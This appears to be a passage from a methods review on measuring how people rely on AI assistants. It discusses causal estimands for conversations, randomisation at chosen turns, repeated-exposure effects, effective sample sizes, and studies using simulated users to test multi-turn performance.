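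A transcript isn't enough to tell whether users read work before using it, because pasting a paragraph immediately and pasting it after ten minutes' thought leave the same messages. A behaviour log can at least record the ten-minute delay. But it would not have shown that Marta sent the residents' report unread unless it also covered the program she sent it from.

These approaches record what people asked, kept or did. None measures the unit of evidence, which is how a reply changed a person's opinion of the assistant's reliability. Researchers could also ask people during the session, as Biswas and colleagues did after every trial, but that may disturb the behaviour under study. When Liu and colleagues tried having people describe their thoughts as they worked, some stopped talking if nobody supervised them, and supervision increased their mental load. The researchers instead used a questionnaire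 after each task, which produced general impressions and few reasons for particular actions.

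## What can be randomised in a conversation, and what that identifies

Transcripts and logs seldom show what causes people to rely on an assistant. In the Othello experiment, Li and colleagues found that people tended to play better alone afterwards if the assistant had explained the position more often (a correlation of +0.23) and worse if it had supplied the next move more often (−0.24). These correlations don't establish that assistants should explain more and supply fewer moves, because the assistant's replies depended on what players asked for, and players who simply asked for the move may have cared less about learning the game in the first place.

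The usual solution is to assign treatments at random. This is harder in a conversation because the user helps produce the treatment. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) formalised this problem in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, before chatbots were widely used. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) set out the effects a researcher might want to estimate and what estimating each one requires. They write for political scientists, but their framework also applies to reliance.

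### What random assignment settles

In Fresh and Shin's main example, a researcher randomly assigns people a civil or a rude chatbot to test whether incivility changes their view of democratic institutions. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the rude one. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll answers with an insult and the exchange escalates. They were assigned the same condition, but only the troll had a very rude conversation, and the traits that led to this difference may also affect what they think of democracy.

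The comparison between the two groups is still fair because chance formed them. It identifies the effect of assignment, but not the effect of a rude conversation. A design identifies an effect if it would reveal that effect exactly with enough data.

Experiments on reliance have the same limit. When the assistant in the study by Jones and colleagues argued for a wrong answer in the last round, it persuaded people 42% of the time in a live chat and 17% of the time with a fixed hint. The chat was clearly more persuasive, but we can't tell from the comparison whether this was because people heard more arguments or because the assistant could answer their objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments that randomised more: whether people had a dialogue or read a message, which model they got, whether it used their personal data, and which of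 eight persuasion strategies it followed. But the researchers set all of these before the conversation began.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a similar point about learning. It describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which access to a GPT-4 tutor raised performance on practice problems by 48% and lowered later exam scores by 17%. The trial randomised access to the tutor but not how students divided the work with it, so it doesn't establish why exam scores fell. A plausible explanation is that students left too much of the thinking to the tutor.

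### Five effects that are easy to confuse

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Fresh and Shin define one using Y for the outcome, which could be 1 if a user adopts a wrong answer and 0 if she doesn't. Y(z) is her outcome if the researcher gives her version z of the assistant, and Y(z′) is her outcome with the other version. Nobody can observe both for the same user in the same session, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate the average difference, written E[Y(z) − Y(z′)].

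| Effect of | Estimand | Question about reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | E[Y(z) − Y(z′)] | Do people adopt fewer wrong answers if they get the cautious assistant instead of the standard one? |
| Opening message | E[Y(a₀) − Y(a₀′)] | Does it help if the assistant begins by warning that it makes mistakes? |
| Policy | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | Does it help if the assistant follows a rule to add a caveat whenever it is unsure? |
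| Message, given the history | E[Y(h, a) − Y(h, a′)] | After this particular exchange, would a caveat in the next reply change what the user adopts? |
| Feature | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | Do people adopt fewer wrong answers in more heavily hedged conversations? |

A policy is the rule that takes the conversation history and returns the AI's next message, or a probability for each possible message. In practice it includes the model, its standing instructions and settings such as how much randomness it uses. If researchers vary only the policy, the policy effect and the assignment effect are the same. Often a condition combines a policy with a particular opening message, and then the two effects differ.

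The policy must also stay the same throughout the study. If a company updates the model halfway through, or the assistant remembers what worked on earlier participants, the estimated effect no longer belongs to a single policy. Even a perfectly estimated policy effect is an average over very different conversations. An instruction to add caveats may also make replies longer and prompt users to ask more questions, so a fall in adoption need not come from the caveats.

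Opening messages are easier to study, but only when the assistant writes first. In most chats with assistants, the user writes first, so even the assistant's first reply responds to her message, and the effect of that reply is a message effect.

Fresh and Shin also define estimands for an entire conversation and for cumulative exposure to a feature, such as five caveats instead of one. Both are harder to estimate than an assignment effect because the user helps determine the conversation and how many caveats it contains.

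The estimand also determines the unit of treatment. For an assignment or policy effect, the whole session is one treatment. To find out whether a single reply changed a single decision to delegate, a researcher needs to estimate a message effect.

### Three conditions for a message effect

Fresh and Shin state three conditions under which data identify a message effect:

- **No hidden cause.** Once we know the history, nothing else influences both the AI's next message and the outcome. In symbols, the message A is independent of Y(h, a) among users whose history is h.
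- **Stable meaning.** The same message after the same history always amounts to the same treatment, so that the observed outcome Y equals Y(h, a) whenever message a follows history h.
- **Variation.** After every history of interest, each of the messages under comparison has some chance of appearing: P(A = a | H = h) > 0.

To illustrate the condition about meaning, they imagine a chatbot that writes, "I understand your concern about democratic institutions." This sounds sincere after a long and respectful exchange, but patronising after several dismissive replies. Similarly, the caveat "You may want to check this figure" could alarm Marta in the first reply, but by the tenth she may not even read it. Holding the history fixed removes most of this problem, but it returns when researchers treat different histories as equivalent.

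Fresh and Shin doubt that real data often satisfy the first condition, because a transcript may not capture traits such as curiosity or hostility that influence both the messages a person receives and the outcome. This seems too pessimistic for a chatbot that sees only the transcript. By their own definition, the policy generates each message from the history, so two users with identical histories have the same chance of getting a caveat, however different they are as people. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) relies on the same idea: in a system without memory, a user's hidden state can affect the output only through what she types and which model she chooses.

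The condition can still fail if the assistant has information that the researcher lacks, such as a memory of earlier chats, an uploaded file or the user's personal settings, or if the researcher works with a summary of the history. With complete transcripts, however, the greater problem is usually too little variation. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, identify the same problem in texts that researchers assign at random and observe in full. What comes earlier in such a text may almost determine what comes later, even though hidden causes are not a concern.

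### A caveat that only seems to work

Suppose 200 people use an assistant that gives them all the same wrong answer. Half are careful and adopt it 10% of the time, and half are hasty and adopt it 50% of the time. Before deciding, 80 of the careful users and 20 of the hasty ones ask for sources. The assistant adds a caveat for everyone who asks and nobody else, and the caveat has no effect.

| | Careful users | Hasty users | Adopt the wrong answer | Rate |
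|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, got the caveat | 80 | 20 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 18% |
| Didn't ask, no caveat | 20 | 80 | 2 + 40 = 42 | 42% |

The caveat appears to cut adoption by 24 percentage points. This is the first of the two biases that Fresh and Shin derive. Messages follow different histories, and different kinds of people produce those histories. The bias has two parts, one for each group. Across all 200 people the adoption rate would be 30% with or without the caveat, so

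bias = (18% − 30%) − (42% − 30%) = −24 points

People who got the caveat were 24 points less likely to adopt the answer than people who didn't.

No statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the request from the effect of the caveat, because all 100 people who asked got the caveat and none of the 100 who didn't ask got it. Controlling for the request would mean comparing people with and without the caveat within each group, and neither group contains both. More data wouldn't help, because a million users would produce the same two groups.

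Measuring carefulness would give the correct result here, since careful users adopt the wrong answer 10% of the time with or without the caveat. This works only because, in this example, asking for sources has no effect of its own. If asking made people more sceptical, the caveat's estimated effect would include that too.

### When a message changes several things at once

The second bias arises even if researchers randomise complete replies. Suppose the caveat again does nothing, but 90% of replies with a caveat also contain a link, compared with 20% of the others, and a link lowers adoption by 10 points. Replies with a caveat will then seem to lower adoption by 7 points:

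0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 7

The experiment identifies the effect of those replies but not the effect of the caveat itself, because the caveat usually comes with a link. Fresh and Shin call this "feature bundling" and show that it disappears if the other features that matter are independent of the one under study.

Researchers can randomise a caveat fairly easily by adding or removing one sentence and leaving the rest of the reply unchanged. A confident tone is much harder to isolate, because making a reply more confident changes its wording and probably its content. Nakamura and Imai advise defining such a treatment broadly enough to include everything that necessarily changes with it. Researchers could then estimate the effect of confident replies defined this way, but they couldn't tell which of those changes mattered.

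A statement's position in a text may matter too. Nakamura and Imai reanalysed an experiment in which about 4,000 Americans read short, randomly assembled arguments for supporting protesters in Hong Kong. They found that the effect of mentioning an existing American commitment to Hong Kong depended on where in the text it appeared. If order matters in a paragraph of two or three arguments, a caveat in turn 2 may well have a different effect from the same caveat in turn 9.

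### Chance variation in existing logs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request sometimes gets different kinds of reply. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used this randomness to estimate how a model's refusal affects whether the user writes again. Using two public collections of conversations, Kireyev compared nearly identical first messages that the same model refused in some conversations and answered in others.

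Thirteen combinations of model and data set had enough conversations for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users significantly less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

The method depends on the same conditions as any other message effect. Nearly identical prompts still differ a little, and an unusual phrase could both provoke a refusal and come from a user who would have kept trying anyway. One of the two collections came from a site where users could change how random the model's replies were, and the logs don't record the settings they chose. Refusals also vary in wording and length, so "a refusal" covers several different treatments. Kireyev analyses only the first reply because conversations diverge after that, leaving few with comparable histories.

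The same approach could work for caveats if a model adds them to only some answers. Researchers would also need to know what users adopted, and whether a user wrote again is weak evidence of that.

### Randomising at chosen turns

When existing variation isn't enough, researchers can create more. Fresh and Shin suggest randomising the next message at chosen points in the conversation. In the example, the assistant could toss a coin each time someone asks for sources and add the caveat only on heads. On average, each half of the 100 people who ask would then contain 40 careful and 10 hasty users. Nine in each half would adopt the wrong answer, a rate of 18%, and the study would correctly find that the caveat has no effect.

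The result applies only to the points where the coin was tossed:

E[Y(h, a) − Y(h, a′) | Q = 1]

where Q = 1 marks the turns that are eligible for randomisation. This restriction can matter a great deal. Suppose the caveat does work after all, but only on hasty users, and halves their adoption rate to 25%. Among people who ask for sources, it lowers adoption from 18% to 13%. Among people who don't ask, it would lower adoption from 42% to 22%. A study that tosses the coin only after a request finds an effect of 5 points and misses the users who would benefit most.

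The micro-randomised trial, a related design from medical research, repeatedly randomises whether the same person receives a treatment. It estimates what *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) calls an excursion effect, the expected difference in a short-term outcome between giving the treatment at a given moment and withholding it. The estimate accounts for recent history and for whether treatment was possible. For example, if the treatment is adding a caveat to a reply, it is possible only when the reply contains a claim to be cautious about.

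Trials of this kind are common in health apps. *Personalizing digital mental health* describes one that randomised the type and time slot of each participant's text message daily for 60 days, then asked about their mood three hours after each message. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) randomly assigned one of five systems, some of them using a language model, to write each person's message each day. Experiments on AI advice have similarly randomised assistance across separate questions. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one group received one of four types of assistance at random on each question.

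Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, brought the design closer to conversation. Over five weeks, 25 psychotherapy students practised talking to simulated patients. After each session, the system randomly assigned one of four review activities, which differed in whether students saw AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said. The students completed 171 sessions, and the median student was randomised seven times.

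Students rated the version that combined AI feedback with reflection on particular responses 1.29 points higher on a seven-point scale than the version with neither (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29). The effect is sizeable for such a small class, but students rated only 91 of the 171 sessions, and a software fault sometimes hid the questions in the versions that covered the whole session.

Louie and colleagues also recorded whether students adopted the AI's suggestions. Students reconsidered 17 responses after seeing an AI alternative. They kept 2, replaced 5 with the AI's exact words and combined the two versions in 10. Students without AI feedback kept 5 of 10. These counts come only from students who chose to complete the exercise, so this comparison lacks the protection that randomisation gives a comparison of everyone in each group. The trial also randomised only what came after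 a conversation, not the simulated patient's messages.

### When earlier turns affect later ones

Randomising every turn creates a difficulty of its own, because a user who has already seen several caveats may react differently to the next. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They separate four effects, which for caveats would be:

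- The immediate effect compares a user who sees her first caveat now with one who has never seen any.
- The habituation effect compares a user who has seen caveats all along with one who sees her first now.
- The global effect compares caveats on every turn with no caveats at all, and equals the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect compares a user who has just stopped seeing caveats with one who never saw any. It shows whether the caveats taught her something, or made her dependent on them.

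Suppose a first caveat lowers the adoption of wrong answers by 20 points, but a caveat lowers it by only 5 points for someone who has seen one on every earlier turn. The immediate effect is −20, habituation is +15 and the global effect is −5. In a trial where a coin toss decides whether each turn has a caveat, people see caveats about half the time. If the effect fades in proportion to earlier exposure, the estimated reduction late in a long chat will be roughly 12.5 points. A company that then added caveats to every reply would get a reduction of only 5 points, less than half the trial's estimate.

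Wang and Baiocchi propose to randomise whole schedules instead. Some people always get the assistance, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Comparing the right groups at each point gives unbiased estimates of all four effects. This design also needs more people, since only some contribute to each comparison. Their mathematics covers a fixed algorithm that makes one recommendation per decision. They say that language models often fall outside this scope, although the same concepts apply. In a chat, a caveat can also change what the user asks next, so the treatment may affect which later turns occur.

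### Branching from a shared history

The definition of a message effect suggests another design, in which researchers stop a conversation at some point, write two different next messages and follow both branches. The branches share the same history up to that point, so that history can't explain any later difference between them.

A real person can follow only one branch of a conversation. One option is to generate both replies from the user's own conversation and show her one at random. She is then responding to a conversation she really had, but nobody else shares her exact history, so the study can estimate an average effect over many such points but not the effect after any single history. The alternative is to give many participants the same recorded conversation to read and then randomise what follows. The study can then estimate the effect after that one history as precisely as the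 budget allows.

The drawback is that these participants didn't write the user's messages. Fresh and Shin point to psychological research on how people's own words and actions shape their later beliefs. Someone who typed "I doubt that figure" may read the reply differently from someone who only read those words. Jahani and colleagues avoided this problem when they replayed old prompts on a new image generator, because the quality of a picture doesn't depend on how a user reacts. Replay doesn't avoid it when the outcome is adoption, which does depend on the user's reaction. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used simulated users to branch whole conversations.

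### Treating similar histories as the same

Exact conversation histories almost never recur. Even with only five types of user message and five types of reply, four turns could produce 25⁴, or 390,625, different histories. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024) argues that the usual average treatment effect doesn't suit text because there are too many possible texts.

Fresh and Shin address this by replacing the history with a summary, such as its topic, its tone or whether the user has asked for sources. A researcher can then estimate a separate message effect for each kind of history and, if necessary, average them. The caveat that works only on hasty users had an effect of 5 points after a request for sources and 20 points otherwise. Half of the users asked, so the average is 12.5 points. If only a fifth had asked, with the same two effects, the average would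 be 17 points. Two studies could therefore report different averages for the same caveat only because their users behaved differently.

In existing logs, a poor summary also brings back the original bias. If the researcher groups conversations by length and ignores the request for sources, the useless caveat again seems to cut adoption by 24 points. The choice of summary is much less risky when researchers have randomised the caveat with the same probability everywhere, because it changes which conversations go into an average but keeps the groups with and without the caveat comparable.

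Another way to make conversation histories repeat is to restrict what either side can say. Zheng and colleagues did this in part by writing recommendations beforehand. These restrictions make errors and replies comparable across people. But users who can only choose from a menu are arguably no longer having a conversation, and the same option may mean different things at different points.

### Using the assignment to estimate a feature

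If researchers can't control individual messages, random assignment may still tell them something about a feature. Suppose they give half of the users an assistant with instructions to be cautious. It adds caveats in 70% of sessions, compared with 20% for the standard one, and its users adopt the wrong answer 30% of the time instead of 35%. The instructions changed the presence of caveats in half of the sessions and lowered adoption by 5 points overall, so the estimated effect of a caveat is

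−5 ÷ (0.70 − 0.20) = −10 points

Economists call this an instrumental variable. The estimate covers only users whose sessions contain a caveat because of the instructions, and it assumes that the instructions never prevent a caveat that would otherwise have appeared. More importantly, it assumes that the instructions affect adoption only through caveats. A cautious assistant probably also sounds less confident and may answer fewer questions directly. If either accounts for part of the 5 points, the 10-point estimate is too high. Fresh and Shin consider this assumption especially hard to defend in conversation, and it is hard to see how to defend it in this example.

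### How much 1,000 turns are worth

Even with a sound design, it is easy to overstate how much data a study has. Turns belong to sessions and sessions belong to users, so the observations are nested. If a user is careless in one turn, she is more likely to be careless in the next. The formula for the effective number of replies in a chat also works here. With 10 turns per session and a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes in the same session, 1,000 turns are worth

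1,000 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3) = 1,000 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 270

independent ones. If users adopted the reply in half of the turns, treating the turns as independent would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The correct margin is about 6. At the correlation of 0.207 that Biswas and Lin measured for users' scrutiny, the same 1,000 turns would be worth about 350.

Longer sessions add little information. If turns within a session have a correlation of 0.3, a session is equivalent to at most 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, independent turns, however long it lasts. A hundred sessions of 10 turns each are equivalent to about 270 independent turns, and a hundred endless sessions would be equivalent to only about 333.

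One person may also contribute many sessions, so Kireyev calculates uncertainty by user in the collection that identifies users, and by groups of nearly identical prompts in the one that doesn't. This corrects the margin of error, but it doesn't account for users who change their behaviour because of an earlier conversation.

The figure of 270 applies to an overall adoption rate, or to a comparison in which each session has only one version of the assistant. Randomising within sessions gives more precision, because a user's carelessness affects her turns both with and without the caveat, and comparing those turns cancels it out. If half of the turns in every session have a caveat and its effect never varies, 1,000 turns give the same precision as 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1,430, independent turns. A study that randomised whole sessions would need more than five times as many turns to match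 that precision. This helps explain how Louie and colleagues could detect an effect with 25 students. But the gain depends on earlier caveats having no influence on later turns, which is the assumption that Wang and Baiocchi warn about.

It also depends on having an outcome for every turn. If researchers can observe only the finished report, they get 100 outcomes from 100 sessions, whether each session had two turns or twenty.

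## Simulated users and replayed conversations

When a language model plays the user, researchers can follow several branches of the same conversation, run one session a hundred times, or give the same request all at once in some runs and in pieces in others. But no person is present to learn about the assistant or delegate work to it.

### The same request, whole or in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models do when a user states a request bit by bit. (They released a first version in May 2025, and Laban also led the document-editing experiment.) They took about 100 instructions for each of six tasks from existing tests, including writing Python functions, querying databases and summarising documents. The procedure had three steps:

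1. A model split each instruction into pieces with one item of information each, and the researchers checked and edited every set by hand. In one maths problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. In the split version, the user opens by asking how much profit Josh made, and the three figures follow in later messages.
2. GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole instruction and the history, and in each turn it revealed at most one more piece, choosing whichever best fitted the assistant's last reply.
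3. Software checked each reply for an attempted answer and scored it. The session ended with a correct answer or when no pieces were left, and the best attempt counted.

The assistant also received each instruction in a single message, once in the original wording and once as a list of the pieces. Comparing the two versions shows how much harm the rewording alone does.

The experiment tested 15 models, running every version of each instruction ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. Models scored on average 39% lower when the pieces of an instruction arrived one at a time than when they received the original instruction. They kept 95% of their original score when the pieces came as a list in a single message, so rewording explains little of the loss. The strongest models of the time lost about as much as the weakest. Scores fell even though models had several attempts when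 the pieces arrived one at a time and only one attempt with a single message.

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to assistants answering too early. An assistant that answers before it knows how much the house gained in value has to invent a figure, and its later replies tend to rely on that figure. The assistant that priced a heat pump for 20 flats made the same kind of mistake. Telling the models to expect an incomplete request raised scores by only about 1%. Repeating all the earlier pieces of the request in every message helped more, but scores were still lower than when the complete request came in a single message.

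Laban and colleagues think the loss would be larger with real users, who misunderstand things, change their minds or never state everything they need. But some users would do better than the simulation. Marta noticed the wrong number of flats and corrected it, whereas the simulated user responds to a wrong attempt by giving the next piece of the request. The 39% loss measures how models handle information that arrives late, and Laban and colleagues treat the simulation as a test of models, not of users.

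### Less able or less reliable?

An average can fall because a model can no longer do some tasks or because it does all of them less dependably. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues used the ten runs of each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose two assistants each receive ten requests, ten times each, and every run either succeeds (100) or fails (0).

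| | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on six requests, never on the other four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Succeeds in six of ten runs on every request | 60 | 100 | 100 |

A user can learn more from one session with the assistant in the top row, because it shows her what would happen if she made the same request again. One success or failure with the other assistant is much weaker evidence about the next attempt, but after a failure, starting again in a new chat may help.

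Real models came closer to the bottom row when requests arrived in pieces. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. But the measure exaggerates this contrast. Four of the six tasks were pass-or-fail, and on such a task a model that drops from ten successes in ten runs to three keeps an aptitude of 100, so high aptitude means only that the model still succeeds occasionally. The results show that failures vary from run to run, but not that the models' underlying ability was nearly intact.

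Splitting an instruction across two messages was enough to make GPT-4o less reliable. On 31 longer instructions, its unreliability was 19 points when it received everything at once, 49 when the instruction came in two pieces and 71 when it came in eight. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference once there are two. This fits the smaller GPT-4o-mini (45 points with two pieces and 56 with eight) better than GPT-4o.

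### Results for newer models

These scores are out of date, since the models are from 2025 or earlier. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models in early 2026 and found a drop of 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new drop as measured against the list of pieces, and the original drop measured that way would have been about 36%, not 39%.

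In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the design to assistants that search a collection of documents before answering. They split 750 questions that require combining several facts, then tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with seven search methods. Scores fell by 11.7% on average, and unreliability rose by 47%. One model, Gemma-4-31B, lost only 0.7 points on a 100-point scale. The average drop was smaller than in the earlier tests, but those involved writing code or summaries rather than short factual answers, so the difference doesn't establish that models have improved.

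Their data also give a different explanation for the loss. As in the earlier experiment, the list version divides it in two:

total loss = loss from rewording + loss from spreading the pieces over turns

Without any search, rewording lowered scores by 2.5 points and spreading the pieces over turns lowered them by 1.5. Averaged over the seven search methods, rewording lowered scores by about 5.8 points, and spreading the pieces recovered 0.6 points. Some search methods find the wrong documents when the wording changes, and a conversation gives them several chances to search again. But models scored 11.6 points lower in conversation even when both versions had found all the necessary documents. A user who got a wrong answer could not tell whether the search or the model had caused it.

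Training can also reduce this weakness. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to wait or ask when information was missing. They then used each model's own answers to requests given in full as the standard for its answers to requests split across turns. On school maths problems, the training recovered 75 to 100% of the loss. However, the test used the same kind of simulated user, which always supplies the last piece of information eventually. A model that has learned to wait could wait too long for a person who never mentions the missing fact.

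Replaying real questions avoids the artificial splitting but loses the matched comparison. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from real patients, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 for the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. Follow-up questions may simply be harder, and there is no single-message version of the same questions to rule that out.

### What the model believes after each turn

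All of these experiments grade answers. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead tracked how a model's beliefs change as evidence arrives. After each new piece of evidence, they asked a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability the model gave each option. They repeated the question with the options in different positions, since models can favour an option because of its position.

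The simplest task is estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. The Bayesian answer is

estimated chance of heads = (1 + heads so far) ÷ (2 + flips so far)

After three heads in four flips, the estimate should be 4/6, or 67%. This follows the rule Biswas and colleagues used to judge people's estimates, with a starting belief of 50% and a prior weight of 2. Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, much like the conservative participants in the delegation experiment. The larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

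Biswas and colleagues measured what people believed about an AI, whereas BayesBench measures what an AI believes about a coin, a patient or a quarrel. A model could update its beliefs perfectly and still leave its user badly mistaken about how reliable it is, because the user sees only its replies.

Two of the tasks compare ways of delivering the same evidence. In passive delivery, the model receives the facts of a case one at a time, with neutral acknowledgements in between. In active delivery, a simulated user presents each fact in a message written in a particular style, such as defensive or self-critical. The model replies as an adviser before it receives the next fact.

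One task used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Active delivery made the models less likely to blame the writer. This shift was strongest early on, when the facts were still ambiguous, and it shrank in larger models as evidence accumulated. By the last turn, active delivery had raised the error in cases where readers blamed the writer and lowered it in the others. For most models, the average error across both kinds of case hardly changed, so an evaluator looking only at the average would have missed the bias in the user's favour.

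The simulated user's style had no clear effect on the final verdict, but it did affect the replies. When the user admitted fault, models rejected the admission in 6 to 20% of turns, even though the facts supported it. With other styles, they did so in at most 5%. The tone of a transcript might therefore seem much more or less sycophantic than the model's final verdict.

In the other task, models judged how urgently a patient needed care. Even when the simulated patient described the symptoms accurately, active delivery lowered the probability of the correct answer by 5 to 17 points for five of the seven models. The two largest showed no clear change. Active delivery adds both the simulated user's wording and the model's own earlier advice to the history, so the experiment can't show which caused the drop. A further version could keep the user messages the same and replace the model's earlier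 advice with someone else's.

### People and models in the same role

Giving human and simulated users the same job allows a direct comparison. Virdi and Pu (2026), in *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation*, showed people a simple page layout of labelled boxes and had them describe it to Claude Opus 4.8, which built the page. After each attempt, the person compared the result with the target and either wrote another instruction or stopped. Three AI models did the same job under equivalent instructions.

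The target makes it possible to score every turn. Virdi and Pu had 19 other people judge which of two attempts was closer to a target, and used the 718 usable judgements to fit a score from 0 to 1. The score depends mainly on how many of the boxes are present and whether they have the right proportions. It correctly predicted 88% of the judgements by people whose answers were not used to fit it. Always picking the later attempt would have been right for 76%.

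People's final scores averaged 0.749, compared with about 0.93 for Claude Opus 5. Claude typically described the whole layout in its opening message, while people built it up over many turns in messages less than a third as long. Most of the gap came from proportions, which people described with phrases such as "a tad bigger", where a model might give exact measurements.

| Who gave the instructions | Sessions | Steps where the score fell | Largest fall |
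|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 10 of 64 (16%) | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 4 of 19 (21%) | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 10 | 9 of 29 (31%) | 0.066 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10 | 10 of 133 (8%) | 0.096 |

Scores in the human sessions didn't fall unusually often, but one fell by 0.36 in a single turn, which is almost half an average final score and far more than any drop in the AI sessions. A user who judged the builder by that turn would think much less of it, although her own instruction may have caused the drop. If Claude were the only user tested, later turns would seem almost never to do serious harm.

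Virdi and Pu then tried to make Claude write more like a person. Limiting it to four boxes per message made its progress more gradual, with an average of 5.4 turns, but it still finished at about 0.93. Showing it examples of real instructions did not significantly change its progress or final score. Matching the number or pace of human turns therefore doesn't make a simulated user perform like a human one.

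The study is very small, with 11 sessions from six people, and Virdi and Pu excluded sessions in which the page matched fewer than two boxes of the target. Some people also asked for things that weren't in the target, such as "nice pictures", so their lower score may partly reflect a different idea of the task. The scoring rule came from judgements of pages that people had produced, and the proportions of some AI pages were better than those of any page in that set. The comparison on proportions is therefore the least reliable, although the main result depends on it.

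### Training on simulated conversations

Simulated users can also shape how an assistant behaves. Common training methods reward a model for its next reply, which favours an immediate answer over a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded each reply for what came after it:

value of a reply = average score of the simulated conversations that follow it

The score combines task success with a model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, and subtracts a penalty for length. Suppose Marta asks for a draft, and the assistant can either write one or ask who will read it. If three simulated continuations score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 after the draft but 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 after the question, the question has the higher value (an average of 0.7 against 0.5). This is the branching design for estimating the effect of a single message, with a simulated user in place of a person.

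On simulated tests, the trained model did 18.5% better than the best alternative. That figure averages relative gains, some of them from a low base. In maths, for instance, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. Training could also reward behaviour that suits the simulated user rather than real people. If the simulated user answers questions more patiently than people do, the assistant will learn to ask too many.

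When 201 people recruited online wrote documents with an anonymous assistant, those with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time, so the benefit evidently carried over to people, at least for writing. But Wu and colleagues did not set out to measure whether users relied on the assistant appropriately. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered an assistant's questions spent less time on its recommendations and accepted more faulty ones, so the time savings and higher satisfaction could come partly from checking less.

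*Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* reports that the real users also wrote shorter and more fragmented messages than the simulated ones, paid less attention to grammar, showed more emotion and changed direction unexpectedly. According to the same article, researchers still use simulated users because a log can't show how a user would have responded if the assistant had asked a question instead of answering.

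### Do simulated users predict what people do?

Differences in grammar would hardly matter if simulated users made the same decisions as people. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, then chose what care to seek, on a scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario and listed the relevant conditions.

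| | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the whole scenario | 95% |
| Model, at some point in a chat with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant, after the chat | under 34.5% |
| Simulated participant, after the chat | 61% |

Participants with a chatbot did worse on this question than those without one, and no better at choosing the level of care. The data come from 2024, and newer models may do better, but the losses between the rows help explain what went wrong. Many participants told the model too little. In a sample of 30 chats, 16 began with an incomplete description, and in nine of those the person never added any symptoms. Even when the model named a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answer.

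The models' advice was often hard to use, so the fall from about 70% to under 34.5% may not simply reflect a failure to adopt good advice. Models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per chat, and only 34% of those were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Whether a model "gave the right answer" in such a chat depends on whether naming one relevant condition among several counts.

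The sample also contains behaviour that a standard simulated user would probably not show. One participant seems to have deliberately held back a symptom, then used it to test the model's suggestions. Two others described a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant, told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. They ran each scenario ten times with each of the three assistants, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated participants chose the right level of care 57% of the time, compared with 43% for real participants, and did far better at naming conditions.

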